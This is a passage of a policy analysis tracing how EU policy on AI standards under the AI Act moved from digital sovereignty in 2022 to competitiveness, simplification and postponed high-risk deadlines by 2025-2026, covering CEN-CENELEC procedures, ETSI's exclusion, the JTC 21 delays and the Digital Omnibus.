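# EU policy on AI standards from digital sovereignty to simplification, 2022 to 2025

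## 2022: the Standardisation Strategy and the case for sovereignty

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. Its strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or if it forms part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). The Act sets general requirements for these systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It leaves most of the technical detail to standards, which two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request.

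The Commission changed its view of what such standards are for between 2022 and 2025. In February 2022 it presented them as a tool of technological sovereignty. That phrase, like the more common "digital sovereignty", refers to the aim of giving Europe control over its own technology and rules and making it less dependent on foreign firms and states. By November 2025 the AI standards were late, the main worry in Brussels was whether European firms could compete, and the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards were available.

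### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described this system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions.

The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk AI system to log events automatically while it runs, so that someone can later trace what went wrong. An engineer would still need to know which events to record, in what format, and how to protect the records against tampering. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a standard could add a fixed list of fields (inputs, outputs and the model version), synchronised clocks, and a way to detect altered records.

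The process starts with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order for standards. It lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline, and the standards body may refuse it. If the body accepts, a technical committee begins to draft. The committee for AI is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society and take part through their national standards bodies. By 2025 there were more than 1,000 of them, many from the largest technology companies, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*. In the standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex known as Annex Z matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law.

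The draft then goes out to Public Enquiry, during which the national bodies collect comments at home and vote. The committee revises the text, and the final version goes to a Formal Vote lasting eight weeks. According to *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, approval requires a simple majority of the members, plus 65% of the weighted votes in CEN or 71% in CENELEC. The largest countries have 29 votes each and the smallest three or four. Bauer and colleagues count 24 weeks for comments and voting alone. Once a standard passes, every national body must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

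At this point the text has no special legal effect. The Commission first assesses whether it covers the requirements of the law. Outside consultants usually do this work, but for the AI Act the Commission has kept it within its own AI Office. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard and gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the product has to show what is wrong with it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

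Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must develop its own proof of compliance and defend it in detail. The European Ombudsman has noted that following the standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. In *James Elliott*, a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private committees therefore write texts with public legal force, and most of the politics described below follows from that.

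Some EU laws allow the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included this power.

### The European and international bodies

Only three organisations may receive the Commission's requests. CEN covers most industries and CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and both have one national member per country. The third is ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, which companies join directly. It has over 900 members in 65 countries, and slightly more than half of the members are from the EU.

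ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, has 51 participating national members, including the United States, China and Russia. CEN cooperates with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC cooperates with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement. These agreements let the European bodies adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes, or choose parallel development, in which one text is drafted and voted on as both a European and an international standard. World trade rules also favour international standards, since members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are supposed to base their technical regulations on them where these exist.

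Hennessy and Mügge counted the AI standards that each body had published or was developing on 1 November 2025:

| Body | Who the members are | AI standards | Link to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | National standards bodies | 40 | 31 intended as harmonised standards |
| ETSI | Companies, governments, researchers and others | 56 | None intended as harmonised standards |
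| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | National standards bodies worldwide | 82 | About 20 overlap with JTC 21's programme |

ETSI's empty column goes back to decisions of 2022.

### What the Commission feared, and what it wanted

On 2 February 2022 the European Commission published *An EU Strategy on Standardisation*, a plan for the whole standardisation system. The Commission argued that Europe, unlike other powers, had not understood the strategic value of standards. It said non-EU countries were taking an "assertive stance" and winning market access for their own industries. In lithium batteries, facial recognition and digital twins (computer models of physical objects), it said, other regions were leading the international committees and promoting solutions that were often incompatible with EU values and law. It put part of the blame on Europeans for not coordinating or pooling resources.

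The Commission also worried about influence inside Europe's own standards bodies. It wrote that, especially in ETSI, some multinationals had acquired more votes than the organisations that represent "the entire stakeholder community".

The third complaint was that, in new technologies, the European system "often fails to deliver in a timely manner", while private consortia, often led by non-European industry, worked faster. This complaint came two years before the AI Act became law, and the same slowness later disrupted the Act's timetable.

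AI was not among the six urgent fields listed in the Strategy, which included vaccine production, hydrogen and the certification of chips. It did appear in the Commission's work programme for the same year, as item 63 in a table of urgent standards.

The Strategy was about competitiveness as well as sovereignty. Its key sentence lists four things that depend on European success in international standard-setting: "competitiveness, technological sovereignty", fewer dependencies and the protection of EU values. The word "competitiveness", first in that list, recurs throughout the document, and the Commission closed by promising standards "that make our industries more competitive". The EU's concern with competitiveness therefore predates Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the subject.

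The remedy did change later. In 2022 the Commission expected European firms to gain from standards that came sooner and that Europeans had shaped. None of the Strategy's measures postponed or loosened a legal requirement to spare firms the cost of complying. That is the fairest baseline for judging the later turn to simplification, the programme of cutting the cost and complexity of EU rules.

Most of the measures were organisational. A High-Level Forum of governments, standards bodies, industry, civil society and academics would help set priorities; the Commission established it in January 2023, with 55 members. A Chief Standardisation Officer would oversee standards work across the Commission's departments and steer an "excellence hub" of its existing experts. The hub would also supply the technical knowledge for common specifications, which the Commission wanted to be able to use when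 standards were late or blocked by disagreement. The Commission also planned closer coordination of European positions in ISO and IEC, help for researchers turning results into standards, and funding for standards projects in Africa and in countries near the EU. The legally binding measure was a change in who could vote.

### The Brussels effect through standards

The Commission hoped that European standards would influence products outside Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms that want the EU market adopt them everywhere. For example, a company in Seoul that sells recruitment software in Europe has to build in the logging, documentation and human oversight that the AI Act requires. If maintaining two versions costs more than maintaining one, customers in Brazil get the European version too, although no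 Brazilian law requires it.

A harmonised standard gives a company a specification, which is much easier to copy into a product, a contract or another country's rules than the general duties in a statute. In its press release on the Strategy, *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022), the Commission said that by setting global standards the EU "exports its values" and gives its companies a first-mover advantage, since they already build to the rules that others must learn. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said he wanted European standards "to become global benchmarks".

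The EU can also spread its standards through international committees, without depending on the market. If Europeans bring their text to ISO and IEC and it becomes an international standard, WTO rules give other countries reason to build on it. The Commission planned to support this effort with trade agreements and development funding. At least ideas can spread this way. Hennessy and Mügge trace the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group convened by the Commission, which promoted it in 2019, to recommendations of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and to a 2020 ISO/IEC technical report. But agreeing on a term achieves much less than agreeing on a requirement that an auditor can check.

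Both routes favour whoever sets a standard first, because a firm that has already organised its work around an ISO/IEC standard will not welcome a different European one two years later. The market route also fails where a company can cheaply enable a feature only in Europe, which is easier with software than with cars.

### Who may vote: the amendment to Regulation 1025/2012

Alongside the Strategy, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a short bill to amend Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. The Commission reasoned that the system had taken shape in the 1980s around European participants, but that the standards bodies had since admitted many others, including participants from non-EU countries, who now shared in decisions as well as technical work. It called such cooperation "welcome" but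 argued that standards supporting EU law needed safeguards. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the change narrow and administrative.

Parliament and the member states agreed within the year. The result, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), has applied since 9 July 2023. It covers only standards that the Commission has requested, and it reserves for representatives of the national standards bodies:

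- decisions to accept or refuse a request;
- decisions to accept new work items needed to fulfil it;
- decisions to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

A standards body that does not follow this rule cannot receive requests. The legislators slightly narrowed the Commission's proposal, which had also covered the "execution" of requests and all new work items, not only those needed for a request.

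In practice, only the national bodies of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, can cast the votes. CEN-CENELEC (2023) confirmed this reading when it announced how its boards would apply the rule. Standards organisations from candidate countries and other non-EEA members may still take part in meetings, but they cannot block a standard that the EEA bodies support.

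The regulation does not touch the drafting. Experts from American or Chinese companies can still sit in the working groups and write clauses.

### How ETSI lost its place in the AI request

Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported at the end of May 2022 that the first draft of the AI standardisation request had gone to all three European standards bodies, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. The next day Frost (2022), chair of ETSI's coordination group on AI, wrote in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* that all three had indicated that the work fell within their competence.

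Six months later, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December, no longer addressed ETSI. It asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. They had to consult ETSI on cybersecurity and on any specifications for particular kinds of AI system. If the three could not agree on a role for ETSI, CEN and CENELEC only had to give their reasons.

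The Commission gave no reason in the draft for leaving ETSI out. Lack of competence is unlikely to have been the reason, given what ETSI had declared in June. The French trade publication ActuIA connected the decision with the Commission's criticism that ETSI let non-European players influence it and was slow to reform. A protest from Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association that counts "almost all global players" among its members, suggests the same explanation. Bitkom wrote that the Commission had expressed concerns about voting rights in ETSI. It replied that ETSI was already reforming them, that ETSI's general assembly would vote on the necessary changes in March 2023, and that the Commission could make ETSI's inclusion conditional on those changes. Bitkom also argued that leaving ETSI out excluded the telecoms industry, where AI already helps to run networks.

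Given the timing, Bitkom had reason to be puzzled. Parliament and Council signed the amendment on 14 December, nine days after the date of the draft, and from July 2023 ETSI would have had to give national bodies the decisive votes or lose all requests. The Commission nevertheless sent the final request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC alone in May 2023. Hennessy and Mügge call this a deliberate demotion and one of the "sticks" the Commission uses to discipline standards bodies. That seems the best reading of the evidence, all of which is indirect. ETSI did change its rules to suit the Commission. It was still asking for a larger role in AI in June 2026, when *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap* (Preiss and Newman, 2026) reported on the ambitions of its head, Jan Ellsberger.

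The December draft also applied the Strategy's two aims to AI. The Commission listed the Union's "digital sovereignty", investment and innovation, and "competitiveness and growth" together among the policy objectives that the drafters of standards must take into account. It told CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" with these objectives.

### The case for openness

Industry and free-trade economists thought the Commission had misunderstood the source of Europe's strength. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association of the digital industry, responded to the Strategy in April 2022 by arguing that competing globally "requires cooperation, not protectionism". Its models were ETSI and 3GPP, the worldwide partnership behind mobile phone standards. Foreign firms had come to Europe to write standards and had then used them. Bauer and colleagues, writing for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank,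 similarly argued that a company that has helped to write a standard tends to adopt it. A company shut out by the EU may develop its own standard or adopt another region's, and European firms would then face several markets with different rules instead of one.

The critics had a fair case on the facts about ETSI. National bodies already held a separate vote on whether to adopt a harmonised standard, so foreign companies could not force one through. Chinese companies made up about 2% of the membership. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the Commission had given no evidence that further steps were necessary. But the Commission did have a real concern, though it was narrower than its rhetoric about foreign influence. The national vote came late in the process. All full members of ETSI, including companies, voted earlier on whether to accept a request, so a company with enough votes could influence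 which standards were written at all.

Foreign firms lost votes on one class of standards but kept their seats in the drafting groups, so the claim that the EU was excluding them goes too far. The EU seriously considered exclusion only later, in a proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act. The bill would bar suppliers from designated countries from any role in developing requested cybersecurity standards, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*.

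ECIPE also predicted that the new voting rule would backfire by replacing one European discussion with 30 national ones, which would take longer and which only multinationals could afford to attend in full. The prediction about delay is hard to test for AI because, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, CEN and CENELEC already decided by national vote. The delays in JTC 21 are therefore little evidence of the amendment's effect. The prediction about multinationals has held up better. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. This is an allegation, and the voting rule did not create the imbalance. But the rule does not reduce it either, because a company's influence in a working group depends on how many experts it can pay to attend.

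DIGITALEUROPE was at least as worried about common specifications as about ETSI's votes. It argued that a small group of officials could not match industry's expertise, and that their rules might be out of date by the time they were published and act as a barrier to trade. It wanted the Commission to promise clearly that it would use them only as a last resort. The Commission answered that protecting the public interest could not be delayed indefinitely while a private committee tried to agree. Both positions are reasonable, and which looks better depends mostly on how late the committee's standard is.

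The strongest objection concerns the Brussels effect. Bauer and colleagues wrote that the EU cannot write regional standards and expect the world to follow, because it "no longer has the economic size". DIGITALEUROPE concluded that Europe should lead from inside ISO and IEC. The Commission partly agreed. In the December draft, it allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC standards for the AI Act through the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements, on condition that they adapt the texts to EU law. Nobody had yet worked out how much adaptation that would take or whether ISO and IEC would accept the changes.

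## 2023 to September 2025: late standards and the turn to competitiveness

Thierry Breton signed the AI standardisation request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act. The request, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to write standards on ten subjects:

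- risk management systems;
- governance and quality of the datasets used to build AI systems;
- record keeping through automatic logs;
- transparency and information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness, meaning stable performance when inputs or conditions change;
- cybersecurity;
- quality management by providers, including monitoring after a product is on sale;
- conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements.

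JTC 21 planned about 35 documents to cover them. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules would apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to products in Annex I a year later. On the original schedule, companies would have had the standards 15 months before the first of those dates.

### How the date moved

The schedule was already slipping when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. That day Brandstätter reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024) that Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of JTC 21, expected the standards by the end of 2025. In September CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays". The Commission responded in January 2025 with its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which moved the deadline to 31 August 2025.

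In April, CEN and CENELEC said that the work would "extend into 2026", which meant they would miss that date too (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission adopted the August deadline anyway in its new request, M/613, which left the two bodies 69 days to finish the standards (European Commission, 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*). The request also gave them two months to update their work programme, so the updated programme was due about a week before the standards.

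The Commission may have chosen such an early date for a legal reason. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) explains that Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline. A deadline late in 2026 would have prevented it from doing so for another year. The Commission has not given this as its reason.

M/613 repealed and replaced M/593, though it is often called an amendment. It kept the same ten subjects. The Commission rewrote the technical annex to match the final Act, required progress reports every three months instead of every six, and asked CEN and CENELEC for evidence of their "best efforts". The Commission also wanted public authorities to take part at every stage of drafting, to avoid objections to finished standards.

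The Commission's December 2022 draft included the phrase "digital sovereignty", but M/613 does not. The Commission took the new request's objectives from Article 40 of the Act, which names investment, innovation, competitiveness, growth and global cooperation. It kept control of the content by insisting that any international standard used for the Act must fit the EU's values and law.

On 23 September 2025, three weeks after the new deadline had passed, the JTC 21 secretariat gave a presentation to a working party of the member states. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the slides from that presentation, projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The delay was already foreseeable from the committee's work programme, whose forecast voting dates Kilian and colleagues had listed in March: 15 July 2026 for cybersecurity, and 29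 July 2026 for quality management and conformity assessment. The later date was four days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

### Why the work ran late

M/593 originally allowed 23 months for all ten subjects, less than the median of 28.5 months from a request to a finished standard, a CEN figure cited by Kilian and colleagues. At the median pace, the standards would have arrived in early October 2025, about five months late. Under the September 2025 projection, even the first of them would be 14 to 20 months late, so the short timetable accounts for perhaps a third of the delay.

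The late text of the Act also slowed early work on the standards. For almost 14 months, the drafters worked from a bill that could still change. The final text appeared on 12 July 2024, less than ten months before the original deadline, and the Commission did not update its technical instructions until June 2025. But the forecast completion date slipped from the end of 2025 to the second half of 2026 after the law had stopped changing, so the late text is a poor explanation for that delay.

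The committee's size probably matters more for this later period. More than 300 experts from over 20 countries work in JTC 21, and the others work in national committees. Adam Leon Smith, who writes on AI standards, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. By September 2025 its members had submitted more than 1,300 comments on the draft standard for risk management and more than 1,100 on the one for quality management, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The working groups were holding repeated meetings to resolve them.

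Smith and the law firm Skadden, in *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), both blamed the standards bodies' limited resources for the delays. JTC 21 was a large committee, but according to the secretariat's presentation, many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The committee therefore seems to have had plenty of participants but too few experienced drafters.

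Committee members also struggled to agree on which new documents to start and what each should cover, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 briefing from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The briefing said this had tested "the limits of decision-making processes".

In its January 2025 draft, the Commission wrote that committees were, for the first time under product safety law, developing detailed specifications for finding and reducing risks to fundamental rights. That month the European Commission (2025) also told Corporate Europe Observatory that putting fundamental rights into product rules "might appear as a new challenge". A standard for a ladder can specify the weight it must hold, but a standard for recruitment software has to explain how to test whether the software treats applicants unfairly, and people disagree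 about what counts as unfair.

Some of the more technical subjects also lack settled tests, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) show for robustness in *Lost in Vagueness*. A self-driving car must withstand deliberate attempts to fool its sensors, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not need such protection. No single test or threshold suits both, and EU legislators recognised in the Act that benchmarks are missing. Consistent with this, JTC 21 split its main standard on trustworthiness in two in 2025 because work on accuracy and robustness had fallen behind work on human oversight, transparency and logging.

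Novelty does not fully explain the delays. The European drafters of the quality management standard could build on a standard for AI management systems that ISO and IEC had published in 2023. Their standard was still late, although the ISO and IEC one did not cover everything the Act requires.

### A slow system or an impossible timetable?

Those who blame the standards system can point to earlier delays. Smith lists several, including a revision of the European cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. Neither new technology nor fundamental rights can explain that delay. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

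CEN and CENELEC also accepted the April 2025 deadline, although they could have refused the request. The committee's plan was large, although the Joint Research Centre expected a small number of standards to contain the core requirements. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the Commission criticised the plan, which included about 35 documents, in an assessment that leaked in early 2025.

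The timetable left little time to write the standards. The Act was published just under 25 months before 2 August 2026. Providers say they need 12 months to apply a standard, and CEN and CENELEC need about 24 weeks for comments and voting. That left roughly seven months for both drafting and the Commission's assessment, which can take several months. The committee could meet this schedule only if it wrote most of its text before it knew what the Act would say. The Commission had also asked it to involve small firms, consumer groups and trade unions, which takes time.

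The timetable is more to blame for the first missed date. The Commission had complained in 2022 that European standards often came late, yet the legislators fixed the date of the companies' obligations without making it depend on the standards being ready. The committee's disagreements, its inexperienced drafters and the difficulty of the subject better explain the further delays after mid-2024.

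### What AI providers expected

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI to find out what the delay would mean for companies. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included Mistral, the French developer of AI models, and Helsing, a defence company. Most considered the August 2026 date impractical. They estimated that complying with a single standard typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. Kilian and colleagues expected the standards to be available only six to eight months before the rules applied.

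Providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Some legal technology firms put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000, and a medical technology company expected certification alone to cost more than €200,000. Only a small fraction of the providers actively helped write the standards. Smaller firms mostly said they lacked the people and knowledge.

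The organisations behind the study had a stake in its conclusions. They were the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Robert Kilian sits on the Association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Dominik Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck works for the Institute. They recommended that the EU postpone the deadlines and reduce the number of standards.

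The cost figures are weak evidence because they are forecasts by a small group of companies about standards that did not yet exist. Some of the companies also work in defence, which the Act mostly excludes. The article on the OECD site reports the findings differently, giving 6–12 months for one standard and annual costs starting at about €200,000 for small and medium-sized firms. Some established firms, especially makers of medical devices, were more confident of meeting the deadline.

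The complaint about time is much stronger because it hardly depends on the interviews. If the committee votes on a standard at the end of July 2026, no company can use it to prepare for 2 August. Companies would have to rely on legal and technical opinions instead, which Kilian and colleagues describe as costly.

### From the Draghi report to Omnibus IV

While the standards fell behind schedule, the Commission's priorities were changing. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that innovative companies trying to grow in Europe are "hindered at every stage by inconsistent and restrictive regulations".

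Draghi's judgement of AI regulation was more measured. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the ambitions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but warned that their complexity, overlaps and inconsistencies could hold back European companies developing AI. ANSA (2024) reported that he spoke more bluntly about the same laws, saying "we are killing our companies".

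Standards were not central to Draghi's argument. His report's five chapters on policies that cut across industries cover innovation, skills, investment, competition and governance, according to the economist Jacques Pelkmans, and none is about standardisation. Heise online and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) summarise Draghi's criticism of AI regulation as being about the laws and their overlaps, and neither summary mentions late standards.

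Draghi shared the Commission's older worry about dependence on foreign technology and wanted the EU to develop its own computing infrastructure and electronics industry. According to ANSA's account of the report, the few European developers of large AI models, such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had to look abroad for funding. The Commission's 2022 Strategy had relied on European influence over standards to reduce dependence, while Draghi put more weight on investment and on removing obstacles to growth. His report therefore supported both those who wanted more technological independence and those who wanted fewer rules.

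The Commission brought standards into this programme in January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, its five-year economic plan, which it says "builds on the analysis of the Draghi report". The plan included a revision of Regulation 1025/2012 to make standard-setting faster and more accessible. It also linked common specifications to competitiveness for the first time, according to KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation.

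In May 2025 the Commission published its Single Market Strategy, which listed long delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten", the ten worst barriers to trade and competitiveness inside the EU. The Commission had already criticised such delays in its 2022 Strategy, but mainly because the delays let other powers set the rules for new technologies. Now it treated late standards as a burden on European companies.

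That month, the Commission also proposed wider use of common specifications in Omnibus IV, the fourth in a series of packages to cut administrative costs. EU product laws had until then included the power to adopt them only case by case, but Omnibus IV would make this power a regular part of product legislation. This would reduce the Commission's dependence on CEN and CENELEC. KAN, which had criticised common specifications in 2024, took a position on the plan in August 2025.

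The proposal did not directly affect AI. The Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2025) lists seven regulations that the proposal would amend, including those on machinery and batteries, but not the AI Act. Article 41 of the Act already gave the Commission a similar power to adopt common specifications. For AI, the Commission's problem was that writing these specifications would require much of the technical knowledge that JTC 21 was struggling to put into words.

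### Postponement becomes an option

In April 2025 the Commission was still treating the late standards as a practical problem that it could solve without changing the law. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them, but he acknowledged that standards would make compliance much easier (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). If necessary, the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies.

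By the middle of the year the Commission's position had shifted. Henna Virkkunen, the digital policy commissioner, said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect. According to MLex's *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, she would not exclude postponing parts of the Act. The delay in JTC 21 gave the Commission a specific reason to relieve companies of a deadline, and the new emphasis on competitiveness made it more willing to do so. Virkkunen also signed M/613, which had an August 2025 deadline.

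*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a paper by the German digital association Bitkom, called for a 24-month extension for the high-risk requirements. It also called for standards that draw on existing industry practice wherever possible.

Draghi spoke at a Commission conference on 16 September 2025, one year after his report. He said Europe was in an even more difficult situation, partly because it had not reduced its strategic dependencies, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*. He also called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were better understood.

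Virkkunen and Draghi were both open to delay, but for different reasons. Virkkunen was concerned about missing standards. If that is the only problem, the rules can apply unchanged once JTC 21 has finished the standards and companies have had time to prepare. Draghi doubted the rules themselves, so finishing the standards would not address his concern.

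## October 2025 to October 2026: faster drafting and later legal deadlines

By mid-October 2025, the AI standards were six weeks past their August deadline. CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening their procedure. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the legal deadlines.

### A small drafting group and no final vote

JTC 21 reports to the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC. According to ETUC, the trade union confederation, on 30 September 2025 the boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through Public Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a joint meeting on 14–16 October, where the boards adopted two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

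The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally negotiate the text themselves, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments". The law firm CMS reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

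The boards also allowed a standard that passes Public Enquiry to go straight to publication without the eight-week Formal Vote. JTC 21 would then start on the next version immediately after publication and address the comments from the Enquiry in it.

National bodies still vote during the Enquiry, but they can no longer check the text after the committee has dealt with their comments. Suppose a national body votes yes but points out that a test for bias is unreliable for small groups of applicants. A company could then spend a year building a system to pass a test that the committee already plans to replace. CMS advised its clients to expect early revisions.

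Several JTC 21 members objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. Their objection has some merit, because the public justification for letting private committees write texts with legal effect depends partly on who takes part. A drafting group of "already-active" experts also favours organisations that could already afford to participate.

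CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft, and that the Enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. It said it had consulted the consumer, trade union and small-business organisations with a recognised role in European standardisation. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

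The Commission supported the measures. ETUC reported that Commission officials at JTC 21's November meeting in Copenhagen blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A small group can use scarce experts more efficiently but does not increase their number.

The officials also said the Commission would assess every requested standard before Public Enquiry. This makes a finished standard less likely to fail at the last step, but it can cause delay earlier. The cybersecurity working group had already sent its draft to the Commission for a preview. The Commission found so many problems that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

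### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the openness of the standard-setting process. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write the standards, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

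Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She asked how the European Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process when the Court of Justice, in *James Elliott*, had required it to monitor the standards bodies in detail. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepted this duty. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it said it had no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard met the legal requirements.

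Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways to get those bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with these suggestions.

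The complainant therefore won support for more transparency, but the Ombudsman did not rule that the Commission had acted wrongly. She can act on CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission. Her decision came six weeks after the first AI standard gained legal effect.

### What the Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act. Its most important change was to Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act begins to apply.

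Under the proposal, the Commission would first have had to confirm in a decision that companies had adequate support for complying with the high-risk rules. This support could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the Commission could have adopted the decision before all the standards were finished. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it.

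Under the proposal, the rules would also have applied by 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and by 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, even without the Commission's confirmation. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for Annex III systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed it for Annex I systems.

According to ETUC's summary, companies would "only have to apply the rules" once the necessary support tools and standards were in place. This was true only until the latest application dates, when the rules would apply even if the tools and standards were not ready. If they were ready sooner, the rules could apply earlier.

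Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission tied this exemption to the new dates, so postponing the rules also gave companies more time to market systems that would be exempt.

The Commission also wanted to remove two duties that had little to do with standards. Companies would no longer have had to ensure that their staff understand AI (Article 4) or register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules (Article 49). Parliament and Council later kept both duties in a weaker form.

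### One company under each version

The table shows when the high-risk rules would apply to a new product from a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, an Annex III use. The early case assumes that the Commission gave its confirmation on 15 January 2027, shortly after the standards were due.

| Version of the law | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 |
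| Proposal, confirmation on 15 January 2027 | 15 July 2027 |
| Proposal, no confirmation | 2 December 2027 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 |

Under the original Act, the company would have had to comply without any harmonised standards. With an early confirmation, it would have had standards or other official support, but only six months' notice of the compliance deadline. Providers interviewed by Kilian and colleagues had estimated that applying one standard takes about twelve months, so a trigger meant to help companies could have left them with too little time.

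Under the adopted law, the company's deadline is the latest date in the proposal, which the company has known since July 2026. If it puts the product on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, which matters for software that developers update often. If the product is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

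### Why Parliament and Council chose fixed dates

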